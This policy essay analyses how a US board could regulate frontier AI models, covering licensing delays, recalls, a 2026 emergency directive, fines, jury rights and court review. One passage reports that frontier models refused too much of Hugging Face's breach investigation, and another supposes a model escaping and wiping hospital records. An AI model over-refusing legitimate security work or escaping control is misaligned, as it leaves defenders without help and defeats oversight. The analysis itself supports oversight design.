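Approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a long time. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale said the application had cost more than $500 million and taken two million hours of work.

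The largest AI developers could afford $500 million, but they couldn't wait four years. If a developer released a model every three months, a review as long as Vogtle's would have spanned 16 releases, and the first model would be obsolete by the time the board approved it.

The NRC can be faster with familiar designs. It approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. AI tests should also take less time than reactor reviews, because testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to study the earthquake risk at a building site. Issuing an AI licence in six weeks is at least possible.

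An AI board would still face pressure to be too careful, at least until a president pushed it the other way. The NRC faces the same pressure. If it approves a reactor that melts down, everyone will blame it, but hardly anyone blames it for the clean power lost when a company gives up on building a reactor. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and a year later the President set an 18-month deadline for reactor decisions.

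Licensing does let the regulator keep control after approval, an advantage the speed comparison leaves out. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. None of the plant's reactors restarted for about two years. An AI licence could similarly let the board withdraw approval if a developer weakened its safeguards after release.

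### Product recalls

Most consumer products reach American shops without government approval. If one turns out to be dangerous, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall, but only after a formal hearing. It rarely needs to, because companies agree to nearly all of the several hundred recalls each year. One reason is the commission's "fast track" programme, under which a company that recalls its product within 20 working days of reporting the problem can avoid a preliminary finding by the commission's staff that the product is defective.

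When the commission and a company can't reach an agreement, a case can take years. In July 2021, the commission started a case to make Amazon take responsibility for recalling more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through its website, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. It issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon then sued. An AI developer releasing a model every three months would have released 14 more models between the start of the case and the final order.

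The commission can ask a federal court for immediate action against an "imminently hazardous" product. This power is the closest existing match to Anthropic's draft, but the commission has rarely used it. In the best-known case, the commissioners voted in December 1986 to go to court over all-terrain vehicles, which the commission had linked to hundreds of deaths. The Justice Department didn't file the case until a year later, when the manufacturers had already agreed to a settlement.

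Publicity can work faster than either power. In April 2021, the commission warned parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", but 18 days later it recalled about 125,000 treadmills.

An AI board could expect a similar pattern, with many quiet agreements and few formal orders. Recalls would be easier for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the company can change it for every customer in an afternoon. By contrast, half of the owners of a faulty treadmill may never hear about the recall. But companies settle partly because the regulator could do something worse. If the worst thing an AI board could do took three and a half years, companies would have much less reason to heed its warnings.

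### The directive of 12 June 2026

The government has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models, and it did so without any of these four designs. The fullest public account is a letter from five Democratic senators, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department used a seldom-used export-control power and cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding.

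The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June, the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

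Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress cites this as evidence that licensing already exists in practice. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that the government considered a risk.

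The episode shows that the government can act within hours, as a real emergency would require. The senators accept that officials may have had real security concerns, but the directive was badly suited to the problem. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well. If the jailbreak was the whole problem, an order to fix it or to switch off the affected functions would have protected more people while disrupting fewer.

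The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the decision, because whether 18 days was too long or too short depends on what the jailbreak let people do. It might have been too short if the jailbreak let people attack hospitals, and far too long if it only produced mildly offensive text. Anthropic also had little chance of challenging the decision in court, because the main export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from ordinary court review. A constitutional claim might have been possible, but it would probably have taken longer than the negotiations.

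The suspension also harmed others besides Anthropic. The senators warn that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones, and they report that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of lost customers. But the broader worry is reasonable, because a hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday with no warning and no date for its return.

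### Safeguards for emergency orders

An AI law should keep the speed of the June directive and fix the rest. The senators' letter asks the administration about most of the obvious safeguards, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. The July FRONTIER Act already includes several of them. A good emergency power would have these features:

- **Written reasons.** The developer gets them with the order. The public gets a version within three days, without details that would help an attacker.
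- **A narrow order.** The board restricts only what it needs to. The July bill lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or safeguards, but doesn't require the narrowest order that would work.
- **A way out.** The order says what the developer must do to end it. The July bill requires this and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.
- **A quick reply.** The developer can present its evidence within two days to someone who had no part in issuing the order.
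- **An expiry date.** The order ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it.
- **Early court review.** A judge can suspend an order that has no serious evidence behind it, even in the first week.
- **Notice to Congress.** The July bill gives the Secretary three days to send the order and its basis to the relevant committees.
- **No other route.** Officials can't avoid these limits by using a different law.

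The July bill falls short on publication and court review. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and courts couldn't review a provisional order unless the developer made a constitutional claim. If the Secretary had used a provisional order against Anthropic in June and lifted it after 18 days, the public might never have seen the reasons, and no judge would have looked at the evidence.

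The bill would be the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable. This clause is strong but leaves a fairly large gap, because an official could give a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from foreign rivals. If the official cited only an undisclosed national security concern, as in June, the developer would struggle to prove that the clause applied. Congress could close much of the gap by requiring every order that restricts a frontier model to state its grounds in detail.

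A developer also needs the technical ability to obey a narrow order. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to build ways to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Finer controls also seem worth adding, given the June directive. If Anthropic had been able to switch off one function, or limit a model to customers it had already checked, a narrower order could have left most users with a working model.

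Some emergency power should take effect before the rest of the law. The SAFE AI Act draft sensibly lets the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures take effect only after 18 months.

### Delay, and the advantage of large companies

Every approval system delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous and each review adds 45 days, the public waits an extra 45 days for each of the 19 harmless ones. Some of these may help find flaws in hospital software or speed up medical research, so delaying them can also lead to deaths.

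Security teams especially need good models. The senators write in their letter that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its July breach because American frontier models refused too much of the work. The developers' own safeguards caused those refusals, but a government review that kept the best models from defenders would have a similar effect.

The board can reduce the harm from delay by attaching conditions to a release instead of stopping it. In Brightwater's case, it could let hospitals, banks and security companies use the model on day 45 while other customers waited. It could also allow a public release with the hacking functions switched off. Reviews can overlap with work the developer has to do anyway, such as preparing its servers and running its own safety tests. If Brightwater needed those 45 days regardless, the review would not delay the release unless the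 testers found something.

The other common complaint is that licensing helps the largest companies. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, and critics suspected that a market leader wanted to hinder its competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the critics had a point, because a company with 200 lawyers can handle a licence application much more easily than one with two. Delay also hurts small companies more. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would spend $15 million during a 45-day review, possibly before it had sold anything.

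Supporters reply that a law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties depend on revenue and spending, and one of its cosponsors, Scott Peters, calls it "a targeted bill" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). Exemptions based on size work well for paperwork, but they would be a mistake for a power to stop a dangerous model, since a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's. The July bill seems to avoid this mistake, because its emergency orders can apply to any developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue.

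Congress could also help small developers by having the board test their models first and for free, and use a standard application that takes days to complete. A developer whose new model differs only slightly from one the board has already tested could get a much shorter review.

### The free-speech argument

Developers could argue that the First Amendment protects the release of a model. Courts are very suspicious of any system that makes people get permission before they speak. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to censors. The Court said that such a system must put the burden of proof on the censor and any restraint before a court's decision must be brief.

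The MONITOR Act would have a serious problem if a court treated a model like a film, because licensing puts the burden on the developer, and a regulator could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never answering.

Courts have treated some software as speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that encryption code could be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other.

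The best reply is that the government can regulate what software does, even if the code is also speech. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because anyone could use it to copy films. Model weights look even less like speech than that program did, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea. In January 2025, the Supreme Court also unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, largely on national security grounds.

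The strength of this reply depends on the board's reasons. A court would look much more closely at an order to withhold a model because it explains how to grow a pathogen, which concerns information, than at an order to withhold one because it can break into computer networks, which concerns what the model does. If the board stopped a model for criticising the President, it should lose in court. Congress could make the law safer by forbidding orders based on a model's political opinions and by exempting research papers from licensing. A time limit and fast court review would also help satisfy Freedman.

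No court has settled how the First Amendment applies to frontier models. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a case about a teenager's suicide, but that ruling came at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other judges.

### Models whose weights are already public

A release order works well only while the developer still controls the model. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone with enough computing power can run them, remove the safeguards and share copies. The board could order the developer to take down the original file, but this would have almost no effect on copies already shared.

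Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and worked with them to get around it. The order might stop a partner company from hosting a slightly altered copy. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier, and it would have little practical effect on a company in another country.

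Foreign models make this problem worse. The senators note that many Chinese models are cheap, widely available and easy to use. If a Chinese company later published weights as dangerous as Brightwater's, stopping Brightwater's release would only have delayed an attacker until then.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from release orders, but it hardly justifies giving up on them. A delay of a few months is useful if software companies spend it fixing the flaws that the model can exploit. The board could help by giving those companies its findings on the day it stops the release. It also makes sense to require more before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it sells access through its own servers, where Brightwater, for example, could correct a mistake by switching the model off. Before a public release of the weights, the board should test the model with its safeguards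 removed, since someone will remove them within days. The developer should also have to wait for the board's explicit approval, even if no other kind of release requires it.

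## Penalties, hearings and court review

A developer has little reason to obey a rule or an order if breaking it brings almost no penalty. Under most of the 2026 bills, the board or its host department could find a violation but would need the Justice Department to punish it.

### From violation to fine

Suppose Brightwater, the invented developer from the release example, puts its next model on sale without first giving the NSA 21 days of access. Under Senator Warner's S.5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the case would go through these steps:

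1. **Finding.** The director of NIST determines that Brightwater broke the access requirement and notifies the Attorney General.
2. **Notice.** The Attorney General tells Brightwater about the violation.
3. **Chance to correct.** Brightwater has seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access to it.
4. **Lawsuit.** If Brightwater does neither, the Attorney General can sue.
5. **Penalty.** If the government wins, Brightwater owes at least $100,000 for each day of the violation.
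6. **Appeal.** The losing side can go to a federal court of appeals.

The seven days are fair to a company that didn't know the law covered its model. But Brightwater could skip the NSA on purpose, keep selling until the seventh day after the notice, and then withdraw the model, apparently without paying anything. If it had published the weights, withdrawing them would achieve almost nothing. Congress could limit the chance to correct to a company's first unintentional violation and deny it for releases of weights.

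The penalty clause has other problems. It covers only the duty to give the NSA access, so a developer that failed to register its model would owe no fine. The daily fine also runs until the developer has obtained the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". If the NSA took three months to write that guidance, the developer would keep accruing fines for a delay it didn't cause.

### Who brings the case

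Justice Department lawyers handle the federal government's court cases unless Congress provides otherwise. None of these bills clearly gives the host agency the power to sue.

| Bill | Who can sue | Daily fine |
|---|---|---|
| S.5061 | Attorney General | At least $100,000 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Presumably the Attorney General | At least $1 million |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Attorney General, or participating state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation |
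| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, for breaking an emergency order | Attorney General only | Up to $10 million per violation |

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as Legisletter summarises it, a violator would pay at least $1 million per day. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives instead makes $1 million the maximum, so a judge could set the fine at $5,000.

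State attorneys general would be a useful backup because the President can't dismiss them. Under the July U.S. House bill, those who sign up to receive incident reports could sue for fines and for court orders to make a developer comply. But a state couldn't sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. The hold would end only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution.

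A president could use this to protect a friendly developer. The Attorney General could sue first, settle for $50,000 and leave the states with no case to bring. Since 1974, a judge has had to find that a federal antitrust settlement is in the public interest before approving it. The same requirement for AI settlements would make a cheap one harder to hide.

Some regulators bring their own cases. The SEC's lawyers sue in federal court without the Justice Department's approval. The FTC must first offer the department most cases seeking civil penalties, but can sue by itself if the department hasn't sued within 45 days. FERC can go to court to collect some fines from hydropower operators.

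The argument for using the Justice Department is that its lawyers have more trial experience and can keep the government's legal positions consistent. However, the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out that the department might decline a case even after an agency has found a violation, because of limited staff, weak evidence or other priorities. The FTC's arrangement looks best for an AI board because the department couldn't hold up a case indefinitely. After *Slaughter*, the President could tell the board to drop the case too, but he would have to stop both the board and the department.

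### The right to a jury

Until 2024, many agencies could fine a company after a hearing before one of their own judges. The SEC used this procedure to impose a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager it accused of misleading investors. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment gave him the right to a jury trial.

The Seventh Amendment right to a jury covers the kinds of civil case that juries traditionally decided. In SEC v. Jarkesy, the Supreme Court gave most weight to the penalty, because its purpose was to punish Jarkesy, not to repay his investors. The charge was also close to fraud, which juries have decided for centuries. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

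Telephone companies soon tested whether the ruling applied to FCC fines. In 2024, the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint about $196 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid and then sued, arguing that they should have had a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others upheld the fines against the other companies.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency can make initial findings without a jury, as long as a jury can reconsider everything before the company's obligation becomes final. An FCC fine meets this test because the company doesn't have to pay it straight away. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and the court gives the FCC's findings no weight at trial. The unpaid fine earns no interest, and the FCC can't use it against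 the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties by taking money from people's wages.

Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the rest of the Court about juries. He wanted to return the companies' money because they had honestly believed they had to pay it.

This makes an in-house fine more like a settlement offer. Many companies will still pay, because a trial is expensive and can damage their reputation. But a company with a good defence now has more reason to refuse, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the whole case. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* contrasts this with "simply rubberstamping" the FCC's findings.

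### What the board could do without a court

Applied to an AI board, the two rulings suggest roughly this division:

| Sanction | Could the board impose it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a finding that a developer broke a rule | Yes |
| Order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, if the statute allows it, with court review afterwards |
| Refuse or withdraw a licence | Yes, under a licensing law |
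| Propose a fine that the developer can refuse until a jury trial | Yes |
| Collect a fine that the developer disputes | Probably only after a trial |
| Impose a criminal fine or prison sentence | No |

The board would therefore keep its fastest powers, such as ordering the withdrawal of a dangerous model. That order prevents harm and doesn't punish anyone, so it is much less likely to require a jury.

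The board may be able to impose some binding fines in-house. In Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC (1977), the Supreme Court allowed such fines for breaches of technical workplace safety rules, which had no close equivalent in older law. The board might therefore be able to fine a company for filing an incident report two days late, but probably not for lying in the report, which is too similar to fraud. But in Jarkesy the Court warned against reading such exceptions broadly, so copying the FCC's system would be safer.

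Copying it would prevent the board from refusing Brightwater's next licence because of an unpaid fine. The statute should state that the board may still consider the conduct behind the fine. The Justice Department should also have much less than five years to sue, perhaps six months.

Congress could instead let a developer choose between a hearing at the board and a trial in court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC ruling gives this approach some support. A developer might well choose the board if the evidence included trade secrets it didn't want to discuss in a public courtroom.

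### Would the fines deter anyone?

OpenAI's finance chief reported in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. That is about $1.64 billion every 30 days, and the current figure is probably higher. Alphabet took in about $403 billion in 2025, or $33.1 billion every 30 days. The table shows what one 30-day violation would cost each company.

| Rate | Fine for 30 days | Share of OpenAI's revenue for 30 days | Share of Alphabet's revenue for 30 days |
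|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day | $3 million | 0.18% | 0.009% |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | 18% | 0.9% |
| 3 percent of yearly revenue | $600 million for OpenAI, $12.1 billion for Alphabet | 37% | 37% |

At the minimum rate in S.5061, Alphabet would earn enough to pay for the whole month's violation in about four minutes.

Revenue is only part of the comparison, because a company deciding whether to break a rule would care more about what it gains by doing so. A purely selfish company would obey only if:

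*chance of paying the fine × fine > profit from the violation*

Suppose Brightwater could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model 30 days early, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a fine for it. To make the early release unprofitable on average, the fine would have to be more than $200 million, or about $6.7 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be far too small, but the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order would be enough.

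The chance that a developer is fined depends on the violation. A model's release is public, so the NSA would easily notice that it never got access. A developer that secretly let an untested model run on its own network might have only a 5 percent chance of getting caught. The fine would then have to be over $2 billion to deter the same $100 million gain. Inspectors and whistleblowers make getting caught more likely, so they can deter violations as much as a larger fine can.

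Flat fines are also much harder on small companies. Tarn, the invented company with $10 million in yearly revenue, would owe $3 million for a 30-day violation of S.5061, more than three and a half times its revenue over the same period. If a $1 million daily minimum applied to Tarn, the fine would equal its yearly revenue after ten days, even for a missing form.

Congress could base the maximum fine on revenue, as the European Union's AI Act does, and let the judge choose a lower amount for honest mistakes. The Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But revenue can be a poor measure of an AI company's ability to pay. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales would owe very little under a percentage alone, so the law would still need a daily fine as an alternative.

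A fine, however large, can't enforce safer behaviour that the law doesn't require. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could face a fine of $1 million a day for refusing to give its auditor records. If the auditor recommended better security, the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do about it, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to follow the recommendation. Unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order, a developer could apparently file every report on time, explain that it planned to do very little, and owe nothing.

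### What other regulators have collected

| Regulator | Maximum civil penalty in 2025 | A large case |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | About $1.18 million per violation for a company's most serious offences; in court, the company's gain if that is larger | BP, $525 million (2012) |
| FTC | $53,088 per violation | Facebook, $5 billion (2019) |
| NRC | About $372,000 per violation per day | FirstEnergy, $5.45 million (2005) |

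BP paid the SEC a penalty for misleading investors about how much oil was leaking from its Deepwater Horizon well. The penalty was among the largest in the SEC's history, but it equaled about half a day of BP's revenue.

The FTC's limit per violation is small, but penalties can add up because each customer a company deceives may count as a separate violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, far more than any of the AI bills would impose for one 30-day violation. Even so, Facebook's share price rose on the day the press reported the amount, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

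The NRC's largest fine was the $5.45 million it charged FirstEnergy over the corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But the plant also needed the NRC's permission to restart, and it stayed shut for two years. The repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million, more than 100 times the fine. An AI developer would probably worry more about a two-month delay to its best model than about a $60 million penalty.

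### Sanctions other than fines

A company can settle a case through a consent order, in which it agrees to binding conditions. An AI board could use one to make a developer keep detailed logs or pay for an outside monitor. This would be quicker than a trial and could address problems that no rule covers yet. The weakness is that someone has to check that the company complies. Facebook accepted its first FTC privacy order in 2012 but wasn't fined for breaking it until 2019, when the penalty was $5 billion.

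**Loss of federal contracts.** The government can refuse new contracts to a company that has shown it isn't responsible. It did this to BP in November 2012, after the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and lifted the ban in March 2014. A ban could hurt a developer that sells to the Pentagon, but the government might also lose access to the best model for finding flaws in its own networks. The sanction is also easy to misuse against a company that has quarrelled with the White House. The board should have to publish its findings before any agency relies on them to refuse a contract.

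**Personal liability.** The company pays the fine, so the executive who chose to take the risk may lose nothing. Facebook's 2019 settlement dealt with this by requiring Mark Zuckerberg to certify personally every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. An AI law could require a developer's chief executive to certify that the company follows its published safety framework. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the lead auditor but not from the chief executive.

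**Criminal penalties.** Under the July FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million per violation. This should deter executives whom a company fine might not. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Juries convicted two former employees of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant of misleading the NRC, and both received probation. Prosecutors didn't charge any senior executives, so a law meant to change executives' decisions should make clear who is responsible.

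It makes sense to limit prison sentences to deliberate violations and lies. If an engineer could go to prison for an honest mistake in a test, developers would have trouble hiring safety staff, and the staff they had would write down much less.

### Lawsuits by people who were harmed

Civil penalties go to the government, so they don't compensate a hospital that loses its patient records because of an escaped model. The hospital would have to sue, usually under state law, and show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage.

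The July FRONTIER Act gives victims no new right to sue a developer, but it leaves general state laws in place, so an ordinary negligence case could probably continue. The bill protects auditors from lawsuits unless willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, and a victim would then need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital couldn't sue an auditor over lost records.

State negligence claims should also survive the SAFE AI Act draft, which lets states go further. The draft's safety standards could make those claims easier to win, because in many states breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or at least as evidence of it. If a government standard required developers to isolate hacking tests and Brightwater hadn't done so, the hospital wouldn't need to persuade a jury that isolation was a reasonable precaution.

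Other proposals would increase developers' responsibility more directly. In September, senators were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under this duty, the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A House Democrat's draft bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

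One advantage of lawsuits over a board is that they don't depend on the President. But they usually come after the harm, and the developer may not have enough money to pay. A start-up with $50 million that caused $5 billion in damage could cover 1 percent of it. Nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. A similar requirement for AI developers would help victims and give insurers a reason to check safety practices, though insurers would struggle to set a price because they have no record of AI catastrophes.

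### Challenging the board in court

A company can normally ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the case starts in a district court, often one near the company's headquarters. Congress sends challenges to many FERC and NRC decisions straight to a court of appeals, where three judges review the agency's written record. Skipping the district court saves time and suits a rule that took a year to write. A district judge can hear witnesses, which is more useful for an emergency order written in a week.

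The July FRONTIER Act sends all challenges to emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, and the losing side has 30 days to appeal. Using one court would prevent developers from seeking out a friendly judge and would give the court's judges experience with AI evidence.

The judge could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the usual standard for agency decisions. The Secretary would have to show that the important evidence was considered and the order sensibly explained. The judge wouldn't repeat the tests or ask whether a different decision would have been wiser.

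Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess technical predictions. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A board that had tested a model carefully would therefore have a good chance of winning a dispute over the model's hacking ability. After Loper Bright, however, courts would not give the board the same deference on what the statute means.

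Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. This is sensible, since otherwise a developer could release a dangerous model just by suing. But the bill makes suspension unusually hard. Judges can normally suspend an agency's order after considering who is likely to win, whether the company would suffer irreparable harm, and the public interest. Under the bill, the judge could suspend a final order only after finding it unlawful.

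If the judge took 80 of a final order's 90 days to study the evidence, a developer with a strong case would get back at most ten days of sales. It usually couldn't recover its losses from the other 80 days from the government, because the general law on reviewing agency decisions doesn't allow money damages. Letting the judge use the ordinary test for pausing an order would protect the developer better, and the judge could still leave the order in place if the danger looked real.

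The same bill would prevent a developer from ignoring a final order and then arguing in the penalty case that the order was invalid. The developer would have to challenge the order separately. In the penalty case, a jury would probably decide whether the developer had broken the order and the judge would set the penalty amount, as the Supreme Court held for water pollution fines in Tull v. United States (1987).

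A member of the public who thinks the board has done too little would have much more trouble challenging it than a developer that thinks it has gone too far. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts usually can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. If the board chose to ignore evidence that Brightwater's model was dangerous, a hospital probably couldn't make a judge order the board to act.

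Congress can change this by giving the board a specific duty. For example, the statute could require the board to issue a written decision within 30 days whenever testers report that a model meets the definition of catastrophic risk. A court could then at least enforce the deadline. The hospital would still need to show that the board's inaction threatened it in particular, which might be difficult before an attack. Congress could therefore also let state attorneys general bring the case.
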